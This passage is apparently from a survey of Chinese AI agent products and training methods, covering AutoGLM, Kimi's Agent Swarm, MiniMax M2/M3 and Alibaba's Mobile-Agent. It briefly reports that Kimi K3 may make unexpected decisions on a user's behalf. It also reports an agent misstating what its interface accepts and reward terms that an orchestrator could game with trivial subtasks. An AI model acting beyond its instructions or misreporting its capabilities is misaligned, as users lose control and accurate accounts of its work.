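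The first reason was topical because ByteDance and Nubia had shown their phone a week earlier. The second is hard to reconcile with the cloud phone, which had put some of that data on Zhipu's servers only months before. The open version limits what Zhipu can see, but it lacks the cloud phone's isolation. The agent works in the user's real accounts, where its mistakes can do more damage.

The privacy benefit also depends on where the model runs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, nine billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, too much for most phones, so the model needs a computer with a good graphics card. The sample command in Zhipu's developer guide, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, avoids this requirement by connecting to a copy of the model hosted on ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, but this sends the screenshots outside the user's home.

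### One task, step by step

In the guide, users set up an Android phone by tapping its build number ten times to turn on developer mode, enabling USB debugging, installing a special keyboard and connecting the phone to a computer. The harness on the computer then controls the phone through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool programmers use to test apps. This method doesn't require the manufacturer's permission, which ByteDance's assistant relies on, but few ordinary users would go to the trouble.

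The model has ten actions, such as launching an app, tapping, typing, swiping and waiting. Suppose the user asks it to find wireless earphones on eBay and save the first pair to a watchlist. A run might go like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model answers with Launch and the name of the app.
2. On the next screenshot, the model finds the search box and answers with Tap and its coordinates. It then uses Type to enter "wireless earphones".
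3. The results are still loading, so the model chooses Wait. Once they appear, it taps the first pair and then the heart icon that saves it.
4. eBay asks the user to sign in. The model answers with Take_over, the action for logins and captchas, and the harness pauses.
5. The user types the password on the phone and tells the harness to continue.
6. The harness takes a new screenshot. The model checks whether the heart is filled in, taps it again if necessary, and ends the task.

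The user never has to give the agent the password. For other sensitive actions, such as a payment, the harness can prompt the user for confirmation, and the agent carries out the step itself if the user agrees. The handover in step 4 happens only if the model recognises the login page and chooses Take_over.

The open model's Tap action takes coordinates directly, so one model now both plans the actions and chooses where to tap. This gives Zhipu's phone agent much the same design as UI-TARS.

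### Was it the first phone agent?

The AutoGLM team writes that the industry regarded the October 2024 release as the world's first AI agent with true phone-use abilities. Ten months later the press gave AutoGLM 2.0 the same title, and *From Mobile Phones to AI Assistants* (Gong, 2025) called it "the world's first mobile phone agent". The two claims conflict, and research systems came before both versions.

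Zhipu's own researchers cite several precedents. Xu and colleagues mention AppAgent, a 2023 project that tested commercial models on real phone apps. Liu and colleagues cite DigiRL, a June 2024 project that used reinforcement learning to train a model to control Android devices. Another precedent, *CogAgent* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), presents a model that operates interfaces using images of the screen. Two of its authors, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang, also worked on AutoGLM.

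AutoGLM was an early attempt by a company to turn this research into a product for everyday Chinese apps, although the phone version began as an invitation-only test.

### What Zhipu's agents run on now

Zhipu's main models are now the GLM-5 series, and most of its recent agent work has gone into programming and other long tasks done through files and commands. GLM-5 came out in February 2026 with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, according to Malay Mail's *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI* (2026).

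GLM-5.1 followed in April and was built to work on tasks for longer. Zhipu had it speed up a database that searches for similar items, and the model changed its approach six times over more than 600 rounds and 6,000 tool calls. It reached 21,500 queries per second. The previous best result, 3,547, came from Claude Opus 4.6 in a test limited to 50 rounds, so the comparison mostly shows that GLM-5.1 can make use of extra time. Claude stayed ahead on another task, speeding up machine-learning code. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* also describes an eight-hour run in which the model built a working web-based desktop environment with a file browser, a text editor and games.

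GLM-5.2, released in June, can take in a million tokens at once. In one test it used 880,000 tokens to build a complete application for the web and phones, according to iFeng's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's website, *Advanced AI Chatbot & Agent powered by GLM-5.2*, offers the model to the public for building websites, writing code and other long tasks.

In July the company added ZCode, its own harness for programmers. *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026) presents it as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Code. Since an August upgrade, users can give ZCode a goal it can check, such as a program that passes certain tests. ZCode divides up the work, edits the code, runs the tests and repeats the process if the goal isn't met (TMTPost, *智谱宣布ZCode全面升级*). This suits programming because a test gives a clear result, whereas a phone agent usually has to judge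 success from a screenshot.

GLM-5.3, released the same month, kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved on it through further training, according to TMTPost's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3，拥有更强编程能力*. The newest model, GLM-5.4, adds vision and reached subscribers to Zhipu's coding service on 23 November 2026. Zhipu had not published benchmark results or a parameter count for it when TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) appeared. Zhipu could use GLM-5.4 both to write code and to operate a screen, instead of the two models behind AutoGLM 2.0.

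## Kimi: Moonshot's models trained to use tools and direct other agents

Moonshot AI's Kimi agents began with web search, whereas UI-TARS and AutoGLM began as screen agents. Moonshot has tried to train an agent's skills into the model itself, so that the harness needs few rules about what to do next. It trained first for search, then for tool use in general, and in 2026 it trained a model to manage other agents.

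### Kimi-Researcher

Kimi-Researcher, which Moonshot began rolling out on 20 June 2025, answers research questions by searching the web. Its tools are a search engine that takes several queries at once, a text browser and a program for running code. On an average task it takes 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses.

*Kimi-Researcher* (2025) explains why Moonshot AI rejected two common ways of building such an agent. One is a hand-written workflow that uses prompts to give several models fixed roles. Developers have to revise these prompts whenever the model changes. The other is to imitate human demonstrations, which are hard to collect for long tasks and go out of date when the tools change. Moonshot instead used end-to-end reinforcement learning to train a single model on whole tasks, as ByteDance later did with UI-TARS-2. The reward depends on whether the final answer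 is right.

This requires many questions with known answers. Moonshot built software to write them and remove any that were ambiguous, wrong or too easy. The company designed some tasks so that the model could hardly solve them without a particular tool.

A correct answer earns a reward r, which Moonshot spreads over the T steps of the run. Step i receives

r × γ^(T − i),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.95. In a correct run of 10 steps, the first action gets 0.95^9, or about 0.63. In a correct run of 30 steps, it gets only 0.23. The model therefore learns to prefer openings that lead quickly to the answer, much as Zhipu's MobileRL favours short solutions on a phone.

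Long searches also fill up the model's input, and an agent that doesn't manage this can run out of space within 10 rounds. Moonshot's harness keeps the important information and discards documents the model no longer needs, which allowed runs of more than 50 rounds.

Training raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot attributes almost all of this gain to reinforcement learning. When given four attempts at each question, the model answered 40.2% of the questions correctly at least once, so it could answer many of them only on some attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini marked the answers.

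Kimi-Researcher also scored 69% on xbench-DeepSearch, another search test. ASearcher, a later agent also trained end to end, scored 51.1% with basic search tools. It reached 75.0% only with an extra summarising tool and an answer combined from 16 attempts, according to *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*. Moonshot's result therefore looks strong for a single attempt.

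### Kimi K2: practice with invented tools

An agent for office work also has to handle calendars, databases and programs it has not encountered before. Moonshot tried to teach this general skill to Kimi K2, a model released in July 2025 that has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time.

Practising on real services at this scale would be expensive and would raise privacy problems. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how Moonshot simulated most of them:

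1. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, and had a language model invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools.
3. It wrote tasks for each agent, with a list of criteria for success.
4. Language models played the users, each with its own preferences and way of talking.
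5. A simulator played the tools. It remembered the effects of earlier tool calls and sometimes returned an error or a partial result.
6. Another language model judged each attempt against the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

For example, the invented tools might belong to a parcel company, with one to look up a parcel and another to change its delivery date. A simulated customer demands delivery on Friday but doesn't give a tracking number. The agent has to ask for the number, look up the parcel and request the change. If the simulator replies that Friday is full, the agent should offer another day. Once the customer accepts Saturday, the simulator stores the new date, so a second look-up shows it. The judge would reject the attempt if the agent promised Friday anyway.

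This process produced tens of thousands of examples for K2 to imitate before it was trained further with reinforcement learning. Simulated tools may not behave like real ones, so Moonshot used real computing environments for programming tasks, where the code either passes its tests or fails. It could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

K2 scored 66.1% on Tau2-Bench, which tests how well models talk with simulated users and use tools. That was close to Claude 4 Opus at 67.6% and well ahead of GPT-4.1 at 54.4%. Claude's lead was larger on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, 72.5% to 65.8%. K2 may have done better on Tau2-Bench partly because the test resembles its training.

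Moonshot AI released the Kimi K2 model before its Kimi app could connect to outside tools. In the launch post, *Kimi K2*, the company told users that these connections were still in development and suggested they try Researcher in the meantime.

### OK Computer

OK Computer followed on 26 September 2025. It gave K2 a virtual computer and more than 20 tools, and could produce websites, editable slides and interactive charts.

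Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi Agent Mode* gives the example of a user who asks for the code for an online voting site. The agent writes a to-do list, researches the subject, designs the pages and writes the code. If a command fails, it is supposed to change its plan and try again without asking the user. It can then put the finished site online. The user can read the to-do list, open the intermediate files and stop the agent at any time.

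The AI Agent Index rated OK Computer's autonomy L3, with the user as a consultant who gives feedback. It found demonstrations of the product but no benchmark results or safety evaluations. Users could see only a much-shortened list of the agent's actions in the log. Free users got three tries during the beta, while a subscription at 49 yuan a month included ten uses.

One early user's experience was much worse than Moonshot's demonstrations. In *Kimi’s useless “OK Computer” agent*, the blogger Ludditus describes asking the agent to repair a desktop program that another AI tool had written. The agent replied that it was better suited to websites but could help, and asked for the project as a ZIP file. The website rejected the file, and the agent then suggested uploading the files one by one. When Ludditus asked whether it could read a GitHub repository instead, the reply was "Quota exceeded",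 and the agent had not started on the repair.

Ludditus wanted something other than a website and never got a result, so the attempt is little evidence of how well OK Computer builds websites. But the agent was wrong about what its own interface could accept, and conversation apparently used up the free allowance. The refusal came at the fourth message, which suggests that each of the first three had counted as one of the three free attempts. A commenter on the post also reached the quota quickly and could not find out what it was.

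### Agent Swarm

OK Computer worked through a job one step at a time. If a user wanted facts about 100 companies, it had to research them one after another, and the pages it had read for the first few took up space it needed for the rest.

On 27 January 2026 Moonshot released K2.5, which added vision to K2, along with a test version of Agent Swarm. According to Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

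The orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and instructions that the orchestrator writes, and the other gives that sub-agent a task. Each sub-agent can search and browse on its own and has its own memory. When it finishes, it sends back a single message, so the orchestrator gets the findings without all the pages the sub-agent read.

In one demonstration, the swarm analysed 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The orchestrator found 32 video files, about 40 gigabytes in total, and created a sub-agent for each. The sub-agents extracted still images, noted when the player reached a new level and saved their findings to files. The orchestrator then read all 32 sets of findings, created nine more sub-agents to make short clips, and built a web page with a timeline.

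Moonshot advertises the swarm as working without a predefined workflow, but the orchestrator's log in this demonstration refers to a file with instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. The demonstration is good evidence that K2.5 can coordinate 32 sub-agents, but weaker evidence that it would have decided to use them on its own.

### Training only the orchestrator

The training method for this is parallel-agent reinforcement learning. One difficulty is telling from the final answer which agents did their work well. If a swarm of 50 gives a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have divided the work badly, or one sub-agent may have misread a page. A right answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did well. Training all the agents together on the final result would therefore reward some bad work and punish some good work, and Moonshot also expected it to be unstable.

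The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot therefore froze the sub-agents. They are copies of the model from a fixed point in its training and do not change while the orchestrator learns. The orchestrator treats their answers as outside information, like search results. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small models as sub-agents and switched to larger ones later. The drawback is that the sub-agents don't learn from this training to write more useful reports, so the orchestrator can only learn to give them better instructions.

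The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final result. It would probably not be enough on its own. An untrained orchestrator is bad at dividing work, so it can get better results early on by doing everything itself, and then it never practises delegation. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse", and r_parallel counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

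But that reward can also lead the orchestrator to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The orchestrator could still earn this reward by handing out trivial subtasks. To prevent this, Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the final result counts by the end of training.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation, though without any explicit instruction to split the work. They included searches across many independent sources, work with long documents and large batches of downloads, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit.

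### Why 100 sub-agents are not 100 times faster

Moonshot limits a swarm by its "critical steps", the steps along the longest chain of work, rather than by all the steps its agents take. The orchestrator works in stages, and in each stage it may start a group of sub-agents and wait for them. The count is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

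Suppose a user wants facts about 100 companies. Researching 99 of them takes 7 steps each, but the last publishes its accounts only as scanned documents and takes 98. Only the orchestrator can plan the work, check it and write the table, which takes another 100 steps.

- One agent working alone: 99 × 7 + 98 + 100 = 891 steps
- A swarm with one sub-agent per company: 98 + 100 = 198 critical steps
- Speed-up: 891 / 198 = 4.5

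Ninety-nine sub-agents finish early and wait for the last one. Adding sub-agents for more companies would not help, and even if every sub-agent finished instantly, the orchestrator's 100 steps would limit the speed-up to 8.9. Splitting the difficult company between two sub-agents that took 49 steps each would shorten the longest chain to 149 steps and raise the speed-up to 6.0. Counting critical steps rewards the orchestrator for finding such divisions.

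The numbers in this example were chosen to match Moonshot's published speedup of 4.5 times, which is the largest it measured, not a mathematical limit for 100 sub-agents. It comes from WideSearch, a test in which agents gather many facts into a table. The swarm was 3 times as fast as a single agent at reaching a score of 30%, and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%, because the higher target roughly quadrupled the single agent's time but added much less time to the swarm's.

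Moonshot AI calculates the 4.5 figure from critical steps, so the actual time saved also depends on how long each step takes and whether the servers can run all the sub-agents at once. In the same post, the company claims an 80% reduction in running time on internal tests, which would be a five-fold speed-up. Neither figure means that the work costs less, because the swarm in the example still carries out all 891 steps.

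### Does a swarm give better answers?

Moonshot also reported higher scores:

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 37.0% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 76.2% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% | 45.8% |

Most of the swarm's gain of almost 18 points on BrowseComp, the set of hard research questions, came from not running out of input space. The single agent failed automatically if it ran out. When the harness instead used the much simpler method of clearing the history each time it got too long, the single agent scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own test to reward splitting the work, so a large gain there is to be expected.

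K2.5 can also operate a computer through its screen. It scored 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified with up to 100 steps, about ten points more than UI-TARS-2 and three fewer than Claude Opus 4.5. During fine-tuning, Moonshot used only text examples to teach it to use tools on images, and adding visual demonstrations made the results worse. Earlier training had already included many screenshots and recorded screen tasks, so this doesn't mean that such data is unnecessary.

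### K2.6: larger swarms and longer runs

K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* seems to describe the 4,000 steps as a total for the swarm, which would give each sub-agent in a full swarm about 13 steps on average. That would be enough to look up a fact or tailor a CV, but not to build a complicated program. In one of Moonshot's examples, 100 sub-agents matched a user's CV to 100 jobs in California and produced a customised version for each.

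Moonshot AI tripled the number of sub-agents but still advertises a speed-up of about 4.5 times. The gain in quality was also similar. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 86.3% and a single K2.6 agent 83.2%. On WideSearch, K2.6 alone scored 80.8%, slightly more than K2.5 had with a swarm three months earlier, though K2.6 had help managing its input space. With accuracy this close, speed is the clearest reason to use a swarm.

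Moonshot showed K2.6 working alone for long periods on jobs that don't divide well. In a 12-hour run with more than 4,000 tool calls, it rewrote the software for running a small Qwen model on a Mac, raising the speed from about 15 to 193 tokens a second. That was some 20% faster than LM Studio, an existing program for running models. In another run, K2.6 spent 13 hours on a financial trading engine and more than doubled its throughput. Moonshot's engineers also left an agent in charge of monitoring and incident response for five days. Moonshot selected these successes and has not said how many similar runs failed.

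The same release included a preview of Claw Groups, which lets K2.6 coordinate agents that run on other companies' models, as well as people. If one agent gets stuck, K2.6 can give the task to another.

### K3

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

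Independent results support that ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and rates models on an Elo scale like the one used in chess:

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 1,748 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,668 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,514 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 92-point gap means K3 would win about 37% of direct comparisons with Fable 5. K3 came closer to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, where it scored 1,548, compared with 1,583 for Fable 5 and 1,495 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

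The larger input space weakens one of the arguments for swarms. K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without help managing its input, and 91.2% when the harness condensed the history. K2.5 had gained 14 points from such help. Sub-agents can still save time, and K3 used more than 20 at once in an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events. K3 also handles longer jobs alone. In a 48-hour run, it designed a small chip for running a tiny language model and checked the design in simulation, though nobody had manufactured the chip.

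Moonshot warns that because K3 was trained on long, difficult tasks, it may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. The company advises developers to write stricter limits into the agent's instructions. K3's output can also become unstable if the harness doesn't return all of K3's earlier reasoning to it, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session.

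### Kimi's agent products now

OK Computer has grown into a set of products on Kimi's website and in its app. Separate modes make websites, documents, spreadsheets and slides, and Agent Swarm handles large searches and batches of files. Deep Research, the successor to Kimi-Researcher, now refunds a user's credits if a task fails because of a faulty tool call, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*.

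Kimi Claw is a hosted version of OpenClaw, an agent program that runs continuously in the background. Programmers can use Kimi Code from the command line. Kimi Work, a desktop app for Windows and newer Macs, can turn an answer into a small interactive panel that keeps updating from the user's files or an outside service. Users can collect these panels on a page for each project.

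## MiniMax Agent and the models built for it

MiniMax Agent, which works much like Moonshot's OK Computer, came out four months before M2, the model MiniMax built for it. It first ran on a mixture of models, which added cost, and in October 2025 MiniMax switched it to M2 alone.

### The launch

MiniMax Agent plans a job, divides it into sub-tasks and delivers a finished product, such as a website, a slide deck or a narrated tutorial. About six months before the launch, MiniMax had started with a narrower agent that followed a fixed workflow to collect personalised news, whereas the new one could choose its own steps. It tested the web pages it wrote by clicking through them as a user would. It could also take in video and audio, and generate images, sound and video. In one of the company's examples, it built an online version of the Louvre in three minutes.

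MiniMax Agent's launch date depends on what counts as a launch. MiniMax announced the agent on 19 June 2025, a date also given in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI company launches open-source model* (2025). The AI Agent Index dates the platform to 9 June. But King of Computer Media's *MiniMax launches AI Agent feature!* (2025) reported on 20 May that people could already try an agent feature for searching hotels and analysing US shares. The most likely explanation is that MiniMax opened the agent in stages before announcing it. By 19 June, its staff had been using the agent for nearly 60 days, since late April, and more than half used it daily.

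MiniMax did not name the agent's original models. The announcement mentions only "multiple models rather than a unified one". The summary of MiniMax's listing document describes the agent as "supported by our foundation models", but that document dates from after the switch to M2, so it doesn't show which models the agent used in June.

MiniMax Agent plausibly ran on M1, an open reasoning model that MiniMax released two days before announcing the agent. M1 could take in up to a million tokens, and MiniMax promoted it for software engineering and tool use. But staff had already been using the agent for almost two months, so during that time it must have run on either an unreleased version of M1 or something else. It is not known whether any of the agent's models came from another company.

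### Why MiniMax built M2

MiniMax's employees were using agents to analyse data, write programs and screen CVs, but the company concluded that no existing model suited this work, because the best foreign models were very expensive and fairly slow, while Chinese ones were cheaper but weaker. MiniMax said this was why agent subscriptions cost tens or hundreds of dollars a month and single tasks often took hours. In MiniMax's own tests, its M2 model came close to the best foreign models in tool use and search, and was slightly behind them in programming.

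M2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by using only a small part of the model for each token. Each of its 62 layers contains 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them per token. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion, about 4%, for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so M2 needs about 20 billion operations per token, compared with 460 billion if it used every parameter. Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, needs about three times as many operations as M2.

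The design saves much less memory, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, M2 takes up about 460 gigabytes. That is acceptable for a company serving thousands of users from the same machines, but not for someone with a single graphics card.

### What one long task costs

M2 launched at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were $3 and $15.

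Suppose an agent takes 50 rounds to research and write a report, starting with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. In each round the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return another 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. The model rereads the whole history each round, so its input grows from 10,000 tokens in the first round to 108,000 in the last. Over the whole task, it reads 2.95 million tokens and writes 25,000.

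| | M2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 2.95 million tokens | $0.89 | $8.85 |
| Output, 25,000 tokens | $0.03 | $0.38 |
| Total | $0.92 | $9.23 |

M2 costs about a tenth as much. MiniMax advertised 8%, which matches the ratio of the output prices, but almost all of this bill is for input. Discounts for repeated input would reduce both totals. The estimate holds only if both models need the same number of rounds, and a weaker model may need more. The writing would take roughly four minutes at M2's advertised speed of about 100 tokens a second, which MiniMax said was nearly twice Claude's.

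A company that rents a model pays the supplier's price for all these tokens. A company that owns its model pays only the cost of running it, but also has to recover the cost of training. MiniMax Agent could not have recovered that cost alone. In the first nine months of 2025, the app that contains it had 10,300 paying users and earned $756,000, or 1.4% of the company's revenue, according to the listing document.

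Building its own model therefore makes sense for MiniMax mainly because it can sell the same model to others. Developers and businesses accounted for $73.9 million of its $116.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But its gross margin was only 17.9%, and it spent $296.9 million on research and development. Its low prices probably reflect thin margins as well as an efficient model.

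### Training tasks with a workspace and a test

Much of M2's training used tasks that came with a working environment and a way to check the result. For programming, MiniMax began with pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes to a program's code. It kept those that maintainers had accepted and that came with relevant tests.

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and a pull request fixes it. MiniMax's system would turn this into a task as follows:

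1. An agent builds a container, a sealed environment with the program and everything it needs to run. If the build fails, the agent reads the error and tries again.
2. The system finds the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, such as one that opens the calendar on 29 February. It also collects tests that pass both times.
3. Another model checks that the description of the bug matches the tests, and adds missing details.
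4. The model in training gets the broken program and tries to repair it. It succeeds only if the leap-day test now passes and the other tests still do, so it can't fix one bug by causing another.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report, describes several ways to get more tasks from the same code. The system can add further bugs, combine two changes, or reverse the problem by asking the model to write a test that exposes the bug. The tasks cover more than ten programming languages.

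A new app has no existing tests, so MiniMax had a second agent install it and try it out. This agent rejected any app that didn't run. Otherwise, it pressed the buttons, filled in the forms and judged the design. Human experts wrote the criteria, along with advice for the model to use while it produced training examples, partly to correct problems such as its overuse of gradient backgrounds. MiniMax later removed parts of the advice from those examples so that the model would learn to follow it without being reminded.

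Spreadsheets allow a stricter check. An agent performs operations on a real workbook, and the system works backwards from the result to write a question. When the model answers, software recalculates the formulas in its answer and compares the cells with the correct ones. For web research, the model's answer must be based on pages it retrieved, even if it could have recalled the fact.

MiniMax collected example solutions for office work and search from "strong teacher models". It did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included the Western models it has been accused of distilling.

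### Forge

After M2 had learned from examples, MiniMax trained it further with Forge, its system for reinforcement learning with agents. In Forge, an agent sends its requests to a gateway, which passes them to the model and records the exchange. The training software, which is separate from the agent, later uses these records to update the model. This process doesn't depend on how the agent manages its memory or divides its work, so MiniMax can train M2 inside almost any harness, including one whose code it can't see. MiniMax used hundreds of harnesses with Forge, which should make M2 less dependent on the quirks of any one of them.

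Attempts at a task can take anything from seconds to hours. If the training software waits for them in order, one slow attempt holds up the rest. If it uses whichever finish first, the early rounds of training contain mostly short, easy tasks, and the hard ones pile up at the end. Forge compromises by using whichever attempts finish first within a window at the front of the queue. With 1,000 attempts queued, the window might cover the oldest 300, and later attempts can't be used until it moves forward. Zhipu's AgentRL also avoids waiting for slow attempts, but Forge's window controls the mix of tasks as well.

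The model may have changed by the time a slow attempt reaches training. MiniMax therefore weights each token by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the older version was:

weight = min(new probability / old probability, 1 + ε).

The setting ε limits how much one token can affect the update. If ε were 1, a token that had become three times as likely would count double rather than triple.

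When several attempts at one task begin with the same instructions and files, Forge also processes this shared beginning only once. MiniMax reports that this made training up to 40 times faster without changing the result.

The reward includes speed as well as success:

reward = α × r_process + β × r_speed + r_perf

Here r_perf measures success at the task, r_process penalises faults such as badly formatted tool calls, and r_speed falls as the attempt takes longer relative to a reference time. α and β set how much these last two terms count. If an agent needs three searches of ten seconds each, running them in parallel takes ten seconds instead of 30 and earns a higher reward. Moonshot's critical steps serve a similar purpose, but MiniMax measures actual time, so a slow tool counts for more than a fast one.

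### M2.7 and its harness

MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March 2026 and presented it as a first step towards "self-evolution", according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). In the clearest example, the model rewrote parts of a programming harness. It studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the code, ran the tests again, and then kept or reversed the change. It repeated this cycle more than 100 times without human help.

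MiniMax says M2.7 found better settings for how randomly the model chooses words and how strongly it avoids repetition. It also wrote more specific instructions for the work and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. Together, these changes raised performance on the company's internal tests by 30%.

M2.7 did not change its own parameters in this experiment, so "self-evolution" overstates what it did. If the 30% gain was measured on the same tests used to choose which changes to keep, some of it may be specific to those tests. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax hasn't given enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

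M2.7 also helps train models. MiniMax's reinforcement learning team uses it to read logs, find faults and adjust settings while an experiment runs. MiniMax estimates that the model does 30% to 50% of this daily work, while researchers choose the experiments and make the main decisions.

On a public benchmark of 22 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each run, M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of them, compared with 51.5% for its predecessor, M2.5, 71.2% for GPT-5.4 and 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax ran these tests itself, but the result is more believable than the internal 30% figure because it places M2.7 behind the leading models.

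### M3 and the 12-hour experiment

M3 came out on 1 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. It has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, and can process images and video as well as text.

M3 also needs less computation to process long inputs. In M2, each new token could draw on every earlier one, so computation per token increased as the history grew. MiniMax had tried limiting some layers to recent tokens, but the score on one test with 128,000 tokens of text fell from 90 to 72, so it kept the full history available to every layer. M3 instead selects relevant blocks from the whole history. MiniMax says that with a million tokens of input, M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token.

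To test M3 on a long job, MiniMax asked it to reproduce *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, an award-winning 2025 paper on how training a language model on some answers changes the probability of others. M3 worked alone for nearly 12 hours, saved 18 versions of its code and produced 23 figures.

It reproduced three main findings:

- The probabilities of different answers followed the same trends as in the paper when the model learned from examples.
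- M3 observed the "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation, the method ByteDance used on UI-TARS's mistakes. Pushing down bad answers for too long can make good ones less likely too, as probability shifts to whatever the model already favoured.
- The paper's remedy worked. It trains the model on both the good and the bad answers before the preference stage begins.

However, the reproduction was incomplete. The Decoder gives its final score as 0.650, so M3 missed about a third of the marks if the maximum was 1. MiniMax's account of the run covers the successes but doesn't list the missing parts. Matching a trend is also easier than matching a paper's exact numbers.

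M3 was similarly persistent in a 24-hour attempt to speed up a calculation on Nvidia chips. It made 1,959 tool calls and submitted 147 versions. The 145th was the best, running 9.4 times as fast as the first. Most other models stopped within 30 submissions. On a test of training small models without help, M3 scored 0.37, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.42 and GPT-5.5 at 0.39.

### From MiniMax Agent to MiniMax Code

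M3 can also operate a desktop computer from images of the screen, which M2 could not. It scored 70.1% on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 200 steps and 68.7% with a limit of 100. Kimi K2.5 scored about five points lower with the 100-step limit. Like UI-TARS, M3 gives screen positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

This ability is available in MiniMax Code, a desktop app that MiniMax trained together with M3. A user can tell it from a phone to copy invoices from a spreadsheet into an accounting program on a home or office computer. For long jobs, some agents produce the work and others check it, and the user can change the plan at any point. MiniMax built the harness, the software around the model, on two open-source projects, OpenCode and Pi, so its in-house approach applies more to the model than to the harness.

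MiniMax Code is for general users as well as programmers. MiniMax calls it the "general Agent platform based on M3", a description that would also fit the older MiniMax Agent. After switching to M2, MiniMax Agent had a fast mode for simple questions and a professional mode for research, websites and slides. The AI Agent Index rated MiniMax Agent L3, the same as OK Computer, and noted that its platform was closed although M2's weights were open.

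MiniMax still listed MiniMax Agent among its consumer products in its April 2026 annual report. In the business review published with its August results, it named MiniMax Code but not MiniMax Agent. It did not announce a name change in either document, but MiniMax Code now appears to be its main general-purpose agent.

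## Qwen: Alibaba's open agent research and its shopping and payment agent

Alibaba's researchers publish agents that control screens and agents that do research, often with their code. Its consumer app, Qwen, uses direct connections to other services to order food, book travel and pay. The app's ordering features did not originally use screen control, but in 2026 Alibaba built an agent that combines both methods.

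### Mobile-Agent

In January 2024, Alibaba's first *Mobile-Agent* used an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, to operate an Android phone (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, could usually identify what to tap but not locate it on the screen, so the researchers gave it two tools. One searched the screenshot for a word, and the other searched for an icon that matched GPT-4V's description of its colour and shape.

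The agent completed 28 of 33 tasks. On Alibaba's own shopping site, Alibaba.com, it could find a cap but failed to add one to the basket.

On longer tasks, a single agent lost track of its progress as old screenshots piled up. For the second version, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Agent-v2*, divided the work among three agents, each a general model with its own prompt:

- The planning agent, which ran on the text-only GPT-4, summarised what the system had done so far.
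- The decision agent, on GPT-4V, chose the next action. It also saved facts that the task would need later, such as a match result to copy into a note.
- The reflection agent, also on GPT-4V, compared the screens before and after each action. If a tap had opened the wrong chat, the system went back a page. If nothing had changed, it tried something else.

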